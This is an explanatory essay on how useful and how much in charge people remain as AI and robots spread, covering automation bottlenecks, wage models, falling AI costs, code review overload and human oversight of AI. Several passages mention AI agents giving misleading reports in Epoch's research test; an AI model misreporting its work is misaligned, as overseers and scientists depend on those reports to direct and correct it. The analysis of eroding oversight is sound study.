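Lee's most distinctive argument is that the small jobs left over after automation will need people all over the world. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or squeeze through a crawl space to connect one. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but if the remaining 1% needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. A thousand skilled people in one town couldn't do such work for the whole world. Lee thinks it would take far more than thousands of people, probably tens of millions.

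He therefore expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines, hire a person for the rest, and expand the whole system. If a factory automated 95% of its work and grew 20-fold, it would employ as many people as before. But if the human share then fell from 5% to 1%, the factory would have to grow another fivefold to keep them all employed.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to pick up these leftover jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. If one robot could learn to work in any crawl space, a company would not need a special machine for each. Lee therefore treats the adoption of humanoids as an early warning. If companies make rapid progress in robotics but buy few humanoids, he will take that as a sign that people still have an essential role. If humanoids take over a growing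 share of jobs, he thinks they could be doing all of them after a decade or so.

Unwritten, or tacit, knowledge is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

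Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that AI will get much better at working things out by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Lee questions the profit. He says most routine work in a chip factory is presumably automated already, so replacing the remaining staff would save some salaries but might not produce many more chips. Cotra replies that AI companies need far more chips than the factories can make. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, points out that a shortage of people with the right training makes it hard to expand chip production in the United States.

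Tacit knowledge probably protects jobs for less time than having work sites spread over a wide area does. Once one AI has learned how to fix a fault, its owner can copy that knowledge to every machine that might need it. But a robot that can climb a utility pole still has to travel to the next one.

AI might also avoid the problem by using something very different from today's robots. Cotra suggests that very intelligent AI could direct biological research and develop tiny, partly living machines that reproduce themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades. He compares it to flight. Engineers can build airplanes that outperform birds in some ways, but are still far from building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

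Both of them want better evidence about how many people AI depends on now. Cotra would like somebody to list every step in producing chips and electricity, record who or what does each one, and repeat this over time. She would be more confident in her forecast if the number of people fell quickly, and would expect slower progress if automation did not take over more of these steps.

### People as AI's hands

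AI may become better than people at planning physical work before robots can do that work. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how industry might then grow in three stages. In the first, people do physical work on detailed, real-time instructions from AI. In the second, robots replace those people and run factories that build more robots. In the third, very small machines build things much faster than large ones, just as bacteria reproduce faster than animals.

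AI-directed human labour would need no new robots. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI could watch their work and advise them on each step. It could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate thousands of people on a complicated project. Forethought estimates how much more the same physical economy might produce with this kind of direction.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
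|---|---|
| Ordinary workers become about as productive as the best | 2 times |
| Ordinary firms become about as well run as the best | 3 times |
| People who did office work switch to manual work | 2 times |

Multiplying these gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to about ten. They describe their work as a rough research note, and the figure is probably too high, though even a threefold gain would be enormous. The best firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so the first two gains overlap. Without the first, the total would be six. Twice as many workers also won't produce twice as much if they have to share the same tools, and the best firms may have better equipment that advice alone can't provide.

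People at this stage would be extremely useful because output would stop without them, and AI would make each of them more productive. But the AI would do the thinking and the person would carry out its instructions, which raises the separate question of who would be in charge. This resembles Licklider's "humanly extended machine", in which people do whatever engineers have not yet automated.

Lee thinks a society run this way would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would refuse to live like that. If he is right about the timing, industries could let AI make all their decisions and still need human hands for at least ten more years.

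### How fast could robots replace the hands?

The second stage begins when robots can do all the physical work, including building more robots. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots could double.

The first compares the value factories add in a year with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. (The note prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that output were new factories and machines, it would take about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6) to duplicate the existing stock. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times as fast, so they estimate a year or less.

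The second estimate is based on how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would put in three times the hours, and good AI control might double its productivity, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Having AI do the engineers' thinking might reduce it to about one year. Elsewhere the note gives the answer as "a few years", so one year is best read as a very rough figure. By comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

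Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar answer in August 2026 with much more detailed data. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment each has. He used these to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and most of the output went into making more machines. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

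Such fast growth is impossible today because there would be nobody to run the extra factories. About four-fifths of output therefore goes to consumption, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If an economy could build its own workers, people would have a reason to invest much more. Even if they reinvested only half of its output, the economy would double every 20 months.

The change would start slowly. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time, because the economy would begin with few robots and few of the machines needed to make them. Factories might even hire more people while they expanded. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and two more to double again.

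These calculations estimate how fast industry could grow once robots can replace people, but not when that will happen, so Lee could accept all of them without changing his forecast much. Binder's longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, acknowledges this. It argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology.

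Critics of the fast estimates mostly argue that something will remain scarce. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links, and argues that growth speeds up a lot only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks. Binder replies that people can move to whatever tasks machines can't do. If people were still needed for one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

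Binder's reply is also a good argument for lasting usefulness. Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, so even at one doubling a year, people's remaining task would become steadily more important for more than four years. At one doubling every two years, it would do so for almost nine. Binder expects engineers to have automated the task by then. However, Lee's mine in Chile is a problem for Binder because the freed workers may live in the wrong place or lack the right skills.

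*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models bottlenecks, and finds that growth can still become explosive if automation advances fast enough. Lee doubts that it will, so the result narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

Chips may be the most serious specific bottleneck. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that chip production is very complex and slow to expand. The reply was that chips would be only a small part of the economy's equipment, but that the point needed more detailed study. A small part can still hold up everything else, particularly if only a few thousand people know how to make it. Raw materials look less likely to be a problem. Binder assumes that mining copper and nickel could need two to three times as much equipment as now, and finds that this would barely slow growth. Replacing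 fossil fuels would matter more, since it could lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

### Exoskeletons, headsets and remote control

Workers can also wear exoskeletons, which are frames that take some of the load off the back, arms or legs. These add strength, but machines have long been strong, and a forklift can already carry far more than a person in an exoskeleton. Exoskeletons make most sense where a vehicle can't go and the work needs sensitive hands, as on ladders or in cramped buildings. Lee's scattered jobs are often like this.

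But better exoskeletons may not protect those jobs for long. Exoskeletons and humanoid robots both need light, durable motors and joints, so if manufacturers learn to make these parts cheaply, robots will get cheaper too. The person inside the exoskeleton will then stay useful only for their sense of touch, balance and ability to cope with surprises.

A headset with AI guidance gives a worker knowledge rather than strength. A technician at a remote mine could repair an unfamiliar pump by following instructions based on the experience of specialists around the world. One person could cover several trades, so the mine would need fewer people on site, but still at least one. Headsets therefore suit work that is scattered and varied. They would add less on a production line, where a worker does the same job every day and soon knows it well.

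A headset that helps a technician could also collect data on how they do ordinary repairs, including the unwritten knowledge that Lee thinks AI will lack. Brooks cites a report that Tesla collects similar data by having workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do tasks such as folding a T-shirt. The company uses the videos to train its Optimus robot.

Remote operation lets a person in one city steer a robot in another, doing work that would otherwise require them to be on site. This could ease the problem of the mine in Chile if the mine had a suitable robot. Remote operation also lets companies use robots that can't yet do a job well on their own.

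But developers also use remote operation to teach robots to work alone. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Holson says people steer a robot through an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds, repeat it hundreds of times, and train an AI to imitate the recordings. This has worked for folding towels, which needs only a simple grip and a precision of one to three centimetres. It works less well where the operator would need to feel what the robot is touching.

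This suggests that the jobs people can do well by remote control are also the ones robots can learn most easily. Everything the operator sees and feels comes through the robot's sensors, and every movement goes out as a command, so the company can record all of it. The recording leaves out only what the operator already knew. In a job done by hand, much of the important information is what the worker feels through their skin, which nothing records. A team at MIT is trying to capture some of it with a robot hand that copies a person's finger movements and records what its own touch sensors detect. If this succeeds, hand work will also become somewhat easier for robots to learn.

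Remote operation is therefore more likely to shorten the time a given task needs people than to lengthen it. It could still employ many people for a long time if robots kept moving on to new tasks. Suppose a robot needs help for 4 minutes in every 100. One operator could look after at most 25 robots, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. If a better model cut the help to one minute, an operator could look after up to 100. The fleet would then have to quadruple to keep the same number of operators busy, which would take two years if it doubled every year.

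Companies could settle much of this by publishing how many robots each operator looks after for each task. A steady rise for every task would mean that the recordings were training robots to need less human help. If the number stopped rising for some tasks even as new models came out, those tasks would be good candidates for lasting human work.

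## Would it still pay to employ people if machines were better at everything?

It might still pay to employ people even if machines could do every job better. AI time is limited, so an employer may do best to spend it where AI's lead is largest and leave the rest to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. People have a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than the AI would, even if the AI would do it better. The argument is sound, but it shows only that people could do something useful. The pay might be too low to live on, and the work might have little to do with running research or industry.

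### Two tasks and a shortage of AI

Suppose an engineering firm can get only 100 hours of AI time a week. It also employs one person for 40 hours. The AI is faster than the person at both of the firm's tasks.

| | Simulations per hour | Reports per hour | Simulations given up to write one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The firm needs 80 reports a week. If the AI writes them, it has 80 of its 100 hours left for simulations and completes 1,600. If the person writes them, the AI uses all 100 hours for simulations and completes 2,000. The person therefore adds 400 simulations a week by writing reports, but would add only 40 by running simulations.

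The example also shows the most the firm would pay the person. In an hour, the person writes two reports, which saves the AI half an hour. If AI time costs $120 an hour, that hour of work is worth $60 to the firm.

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, mention the common comparison that advanced AI is to people as people are to ants. Some argue that trade could still be worthwhile, because an AI that does one task always gives up the chance to do another.

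### When the argument fails

If the firm could rent unlimited AI time for $2 an hour, the person's hour would be worth only $1. The person would still have a comparative advantage in reports, because the table would not change. Serôdio explains in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that people keep a role when machines are better at everything because computing is finite and has better uses elsewhere.

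AI is still scarce in this sense. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. An Econlib essay argues that computing will stay scarce relative to human labour, because chip features are approaching the size of atoms and lower prices create new uses. But better software can get more work out of the same chips, and companies are building many more of them. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made between 2025 and 2027 could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees if they ran the best current models, or about 8 billion if they ran a cheaper one. The United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. These estimates don't measure the quality of the work, and Li and Bye don't know whether demand will keep up with supply. If it doesn't, people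 will have to compete with a glut of AI.

The second problem is that working together takes time. In the example, an hour of the person's work saves 30 minutes of AI time. If the AI had to spend more than 30 minutes explaining the reports and correcting them, the firm would do better without the person, even if they worked for nothing. Faster AI makes this more likely. An AI that wrote 40 reports an hour would save only three minutes by leaving two of them to a person, so explaining and correcting them could take at most three minutes. As Mowshowitz objected to Krier, a person who improves the result slightly may not be worth the effort of working with them. The same problem explains why people don't trade with ants, which could do some useful jobs but can't be told what to do.

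Serôdio thinks coordination costs may protect people's jobs instead. A radiologist reads scans, but also talks to patients, makes clinical judgements and trains others. A hospital might lose more by splitting up the job than it gained from a better reader of scans. Serôdio adds that firms employ people partly because no contract can cover every situation. Employer and worker therefore have to trust each other, and greater intelligence doesn't automatically create that trust.

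This is a good explanation of why AI that is better at a few tasks doesn't replace all of a firm's staff. It is less convincing if AI is better at every task, because the firm can then hand over the whole job. Serôdio accepts that automation would follow at that point, though he thinks AI might reach it slowly or never. Trust is also a problem with both human workers and AI. An employer can't see a worker's intentions, and the misleading reports in Epoch's research test suggest that AI needs checking too.

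Finally, comparative advantage can show which task a person should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the task will pay enough to buy food. People with savings or state support would probably refuse the work long before pay fell that low, and the firm would give it to AI.

### What would a person's work be worth?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out how wages would change in the long run. He sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. This includes physical work, where computers would control the necessary machines.

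The model divides work into two kinds. Essential work, which Restrepo calls "bottleneck" work, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Producing energy, growing food, moving goods and advancing science are probably essential. Inessential work, which he calls "supplementary", can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. His tentative examples include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics.

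Restrepo's conclusion that computers will eventually do some of every kind of essential work is consistent with comparative advantage, as the engineering firm helps to show. Suppose the firm gets ten times as much AI time and needs ten times as many reports, or 800. The person can still write only 80, so the AI has to write the other 720. The person can still write reports, but because the AI now writes them too, each hour of the person's work is worth exactly the half hour of AI time it saves.

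The same reasoning gives Restrepo's formula for pay in essential work:

wage = A × C

C is the amount of computing needed to replace a worker in the task where that takes the most computing. A is the extra output the economy gets from one more unit of computing. Nobody would pay a worker more than A × C, because computing could do the job for less.

Some inessential work may stay entirely human because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo is more cautious and calls it an "intriguing possibility". The drawback is that people in these jobs would earn less than the cost of replacing them, because if they earned more, it would pay to automate the work.

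Labour's share of income tends to zero in this model, but wages don't. For example, if the total value of human work stays at 100 while the amount of computing grows, that 100 becomes a smaller share of total income.

| Computing, compared with its human equivalent | Total wages | Income from computing | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
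| 1,000 times as much | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Workers are no poorer in the last row than in the first, but almost all the income goes to the computers' owners. Workers' labor also matters much less to everyone else. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but in the world of his model "we would not be missed".

He goes further and argues that total wages would be at least as high as before advanced AI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and work as they used to. Individuals could still lose a great deal if their skills became cheap to replace. The argument also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would still need land and energy, and it might have to outbid AI companies for them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if billions of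 AI workers join the economy and the supply of some essential resource can't grow, each additional worker will produce less, and human wages could fall below what it costs to stay alive. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would also help to increase the supply of land and energy.

The model's prediction about labour's share depends on machines being able to do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, an extension published in 2025, finds that labour's share can stay above zero if physical bottlenecks keep people in some jobs.

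### A replacement that gets cheaper every year

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

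If the cost of replacing a worker fell as quickly, an hour of work that costs $60 to replace today would cost about $4.60 after one year and $0.36 after two. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest soon after AI first reaches a given score, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics exam to 1,000-fold.

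| Yearly fall in cost | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $60 | $4.62 | $0.36 |
| 4.7-fold | $60 | $12.77 | $2.72 |
| 3.2-fold | $60 | $18.75 | $5.86 |

Even the slowest of these rates would soon push pay below what most people in rich countries would accept. But a worker whose pay fell from $60 to $0.36 wouldn't necessarily be 169 times poorer. Suppose better software cut the computing needed for every kind of work by the same factor. In Restrepo's formula, C would fall, but A would rise by the same factor because each unit of computing would produce more. Prices would fall as much as pay, so the worker could buy as much as before. The worker's living standards would fall if rent, food and energy didn't get cheaper too, or if their job became easier to automate than most others.

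The cost of passing a test is also a poor measure of the cost of doing a whole job. A test question includes all the necessary information and has a known answer, while an employee often has to identify the problem, get information from colleagues and deal with the consequences of mistakes. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and often a person's approval, and expected its cost to fall much more slowly. Suppose $50 of the $60 is for AI and $10 is for a person to check the result. If only the AI part falls 13-fold a year, the total after two years is $10.30, not $0.36.

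The measure also covers only what AI can already do, because a job AI can't do has no replacement cost to fall. Another reader noted that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the price cut. These are good reasons not to apply the 13-fold figure directly to wages, but most of them would only slow the fall. The human check, however, could keep the total cost from falling much further for as long as the check was needed.

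### One slow step

When a job is a chain of steps, its total time is

t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

where t is how long each step used to take and s is how many times faster it has become. Suppose a product takes six steps of ten hours each, and AI makes five of them 100 times as fast. Those five now take half an hour altogether, and the sixth still takes ten hours. The total falls from 60 hours to 10.5, which is 5.7 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only six times as fast.

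As in Licklider's case, the person at the slow step becomes more valuable. Before, saving an hour there would have cut the total time by less than 2%, but now it would cut it by almost 10%. Serôdio notes that if people's work stays a bottleneck, their wages can keep pace with the growth of output.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete tasks alone. Using all three raised coding activity, measured by the number of saved sets of changes, by 180%, but raised software releases by only 30%.

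| Stage | Output with all three tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review ("pull requests") | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with work such as review and design. They fitted it to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If the previous stage produces A times as much and people work as before, the next stage produces

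(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. With unlimited code, this comes to only 1.59 at the next stage. Applying the formula to all five stages after writing code gives an increase in releases of about 9%. In other words, free and unlimited code would be worth little if everything else stayed the same.

The comparison has weaknesses. Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, and they may have done so when they were about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Developers who adopted it saved 23% more sets of changes in the long run, while those who adopted the interactive agents saved 109% more. So busy periods probably explain only a small part of the effect on coding. The effect on releases is smaller and less certain. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

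### Do the slow steps need people?

Part of the gap between coding and releases comes from the design of the tools. The agents that work alone can't release software, so they contribute to the 180% but not to the 30%. Humans still handle releases partly because no one has given these agents permission to publish software. A company could do so tomorrow, though it might be unwise.

AI is also taking over more of the later stages. Autocomplete only helps to write code, while the newest agents test their changes and submit them for review. These agents raised the number of submissions by 72%, far more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. Better AI models seem to be driving much of this. Among the first developers to adopt Anthropic's Claude Code, the gain in coding activity levelled off, then rose sharply after the company released Opus 4.5. If the gain had come only from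 developers learning to use the tool, it should have grown more steadily.

Demirer thinks AI will be able to remove some of the remaining bottlenecks, but Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, quotes him as making an exception for processes that depend on technical or institutional knowledge. An experienced developer may know, for instance, that one customer relies on a feature that looks like a mistake. Such knowledge is a better reason than slow review to expect people to stay useful, but like the unwritten knowledge in chip factories, it keeps them useful only until AI learns it.

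More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of the new apps didn't rise, judging by the number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be bad, or people may have no time to try them. A person with good judgement could help a lot if developers don't know what users want, but no developer, human or AI, can fix users' lack of time.

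Companies could find out which steps need people by letting AI review and release some low-risk software, then comparing its faults and popularity with those of software that people had checked. If the two did equally well, people would have been doing those steps only because they had not been automated yet. People could still be very well paid until then. Restrepo shows that workers can earn a large premium while only they can do an essential task, but that the premium vanishes when AI learns the last such task. A high wage for such a task is therefore weak evidence that the job will last.

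### Work that people want from people

Some customers care who does the work, and might prefer a human singer, waiter or therapist even if a machine performed better. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a big enough difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, with enough computing power, a machine can always make up for not being human.

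That seems right for medicine, where the patient mainly wants to get well, but less so for a live concert or a chess tournament, where people pay to see humans perform. If stronger engines replaced the players in a human chess championship, it would no longer be a human championship, however much computing power the engines had.

This kind of demand could also keep labour's share of income above zero. If people always spent 5% of their income on human performance and care, those workers would earn 5% of all income however rich the economy became. Restrepo reaches a different result because he assumes computers can replace every kind of work. For the share to last, people would have to keep spending more on human work as their incomes grew. It could still shrink if a few owners of computers received nearly all the income, because they might not want many singers. Restrepo suggests sharing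 the income from computing through a universal income or public ownership, which would let more people pay for human work.

But such jobs would do little to keep human-AI cyborgs useful. Customers who pay for a human performance may value it less if AI does most of it, so the worker could have good reason not to use AI. Employers would also have no reason to apply the preference to most research and industry, where people care more that the steel holds or the drug works than who designed it. When Restrepo extends his model to science, the pace of discovery eventually depends on the amount of computing rather than the number of researchers. People could have secure jobs as musicians and carers in that economy while machines ran the laboratories and factories.

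## Would the person in the partnership still be in charge?

The person in charge is the operator, the party that sets the direction of the work and makes the decisions. A person can be useful without being in charge. In AI-directed human labour, output would stop without the workers, but the AI would choose what they did next. A hospital director who has to sign off on an AI's plans before they go ahead, and always does, is in charge but not useful. Most defenders of the cyborg hope that people will be both useful and in charge, so they need evidence for both.

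Keeping the person in charge can lead to worse decisions. In the trial with kidney specialists, doctors often kept a wrong diagnosis after GPT-5 had suggested the right one. The doctors were clearly in charge, but they would have made more correct diagnoses if they had deferred to GPT-5 more often.

### Four conditions

To be in charge of a decision, a person has to understand the options well enough to tell a good one from a bad one. They need time to decide before anything irreversible happens. They need the power to refuse, meaning the AI stops when they say no and nobody punishes them for saying it. They also need a workable alternative, because refusing achieves little if the work then can't go on.

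*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) describes Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm stores goods wherever workers can collect them fastest rather than in fixed places. A handheld device shows each worker what to fetch and where it is. Even a worker allowed to ignore the device couldn't do the job that way, because nobody could find the goods without it.

The conditions come out differently in three kinds of work.

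| Condition | Scientist directing AI agents | Engineer approving AI-written code | Worker following instructions through an earpiece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the options | The goal, but often not the details | Only after reading the code | Each instruction, but perhaps not the plan |
| Has time to decide | Usually hours or days | Minutes, and fewer as output grows | Seconds |
| Can refuse | Yes | Yes, but may miss a target | Perhaps only by risking the job |
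| Has an alternative | Another AI, or slower work | Writing the code by hand | Often none |

The scientist is in the best position because they chose the question and can stop the agents at any time. But the scientist usually depends on the agents' own reports, which were misleading in Epoch's research test. A scientist who chose the next experiment from such a report would be making a real decision, but with only the information the agents had selected. Reading the original records would fix this, but it would take up much of the time the agents had saved.

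Whether the worker is still in charge depends on how the employer uses the earpiece. An experienced technician who asks it for advice about an unfamiliar pump can take time to judge the answer and is free to ignore it. A packer who gets a new order every ten seconds can't do either, even with the same equipment.

### Who steers a cyborg?

*Cyborgism*, an online post from 2023, proposed a way for people to keep control while using language models to speed up research on AI safety. It recommended models that haven't been trained to follow instructions. These models only predict how a text will continue, so they produce surprising ideas but soon drift off topic. The post presents this as an advantage, because the person sets the goals when the model has none of its own.

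The post's main example is Loom, a program that displays several possible continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The user follows the promising branches, prunes the others and can go back to any earlier point. The post argues that in this kind of cyborg, "the human is the only one steering". It contrasts this with a "genie", an AI that works out for itself how to carry out an order.

One reader objected that this is true only up to a point, because the model's suggestions steer the person too. A rough calculation supports the objection. If Loom offers five versions of a 100-word paragraph, the person's choice supplies at most 2.3 bits of information. The paragraph contains about 500 bits, at one bit per character, so nearly all of it comes from the model.

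The person could still be steering, since a driver also supplies very little of what moves a car. The more serious problem is the options that the model never offers. If all five paragraphs share an assumption, the user may adopt it without noticing. Researchers could test how much this matters by having several people work on similar projects with several different models, then comparing how much the conclusions vary with the person and with the model. Whichever accounted for most of the variation would be doing most of the steering.

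*Cyborgism* admits that people might build systems in which the human is not the source of agency, partly because an AI is often more useful when it does some of the steering. For example, engineers can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape, but they can't predict the wind perfectly. A computer that corrects the missile's course in flight solves that problem, but it also takes over part of the aiming. The post also warns that people will always be tempted to record how users steer and then automate it, as robotics companies do with their remote operators.

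AI companies have since put much of their effort into agents, which are closer to genies. When Jarred Sumner told Claude to keep working on the Riemann hypothesis, he chose the goal, but Claude decided almost everything about how to pursue it. The hope that only the person would direct the work therefore applies to a way of using AI that is now unusual.

### Minotaurs and reverse centaurs

Sparrow and Henschke call a team that AI leads a "minotaur" because a minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, whereas a centaur has a human head on a horse's body. They expect many military teams to become minotaurs because AI is improving faster at choosing targets and setting priorities than robots are at loading guns or clearing buildings. Civilian examples include Amazon warehouses and long-distance trucking, where software assigns routes and deliveries, monitors how people drive and may penalise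 them automatically.

A centaur can become a minotaur without anyone choosing this. Sparrow and Henschke cite automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much once it has proved generally reliable. A soldier's headset may combine information from drones, satellites and other soldiers' cameras. If the headset marks somebody as a threat, a soldier who can't see all that information has good reason to believe the warning, and ignoring it could get people killed. Sparrow and Henschke argue that the AI's advice would eventually have the force of an order. They suspect that this has already happened with an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, even though a person has to authorise each target.

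The kidney specialists made the opposite mistake, so people don't always defer to a good AI. But those doctors had little chance to learn how reliable GPT-5 was, and the experiments on learning suggest that deference grows with experience. Greater deference would often improve the results but leave people less in charge.

*Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, by the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow, describes a different way to lose control. A reverse centaur is a machine assisted by a person. Doctorow's example is a freelance writer whose summer reading guide, published by Hearst in 2025, recommended books that didn't exist. The writer had produced almost all of a 64-page supplement, which Doctorow compares to the work of dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Nobody could have checked it properly in the time available. Doctorow thinks the writer's real job was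 to take the blame for the AI's mistakes.

Doctorow contrasts this with his own search for a quotation he had heard on a podcast. He had a program transcribe 30 hours of audio, found the passage and listened to it to check. He considers himself a centaur because he chose when and how to use the AI.

Sparrow and Henschke's minotaurs follow the AI because it plans better than they do. The freelance writer was probably better than the AI at telling real books from invented ones, but his workload left him no time to do so. His position resembles that of the people in Licklider's "humanly extended machine". An employer could put him back in charge by giving him more time, without changing the technology. A better AI would invent fewer books, but it would also give the employer an excuse to ask for more pages.

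### When reviewers can't keep up

Another example of a reverse centaur is a programmer who has to review impossible amounts of AI-written code. It comes from the publisher's description of Doctorow's new book, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026). There is now good evidence about such programmers from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year.

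They reached that point in ten months. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That month, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. He and his colleagues estimate that AI raised output at least 1.5 times and may explain the whole doubling. The company had 3.1 times as many changes to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of all changes that | Before | By the end |
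|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| An automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| People approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, and each reviewer had twice as many changes to review. If reviewers spent the same total time reviewing as before, they had less than a third as much time for each line.

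Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. The remaining review may have worked, with reviewers saving their comments for the changes that needed them and automated reviewers catching routine mistakes. Or human review may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, so the company lost little by doing less of it. He and colleagues see the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that many defects never lead to a revert and that reverts don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and that may happen less often when fewer people have read the code.

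Other figures from the company suggest that reviewers were still paying attention. He and colleagues compared code changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. The AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval. But they didn't go through more rounds of revision, so it is unclear whether the extra comments improved the code.

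The company could settle much of this by planting known faults in a random sample of changes and removing the faults before release. Human review would still be useful if people caught many faults that the automated reviewer missed, even if they wrote few comments. If they caught hardly any, their silent approvals would be mostly a formality.

Human review is useful even if it catches no mistakes, because engineers learn how a program works partly by reading each other's changes. If they stop reading them, they will gradually lose the understanding they need to judge the AI's work, and the ability to write the code themselves if they reject it. They could still reject a change, but two of the four conditions would no longer hold.

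Reviewers are under similar pressure elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024, but the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest, though part of that fall may be due to longer changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects and found that most changes people made with AI had no explicit review. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little responsibility for the code than when they came from core members.

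### Would competition remove slow human decisions?

The software company had set itself a target, but pressure from rivals can have the same effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms with strict human oversight will lose business to firms that let AI decide, because AI will eventually make faster and better decisions about investments, suppliers and much else. AI will do too much work, too quickly, for people to follow closely. Governments also regulate AI much less than human labour, which comes with minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes.

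Kulveit and colleagues add that expecting automation can help bring it about. If firms think AI will soon do their engineers' work, they have less reason to train young engineers, and students have less reason to study engineering. Fewer people will then be able to supervise the AI or replace it.

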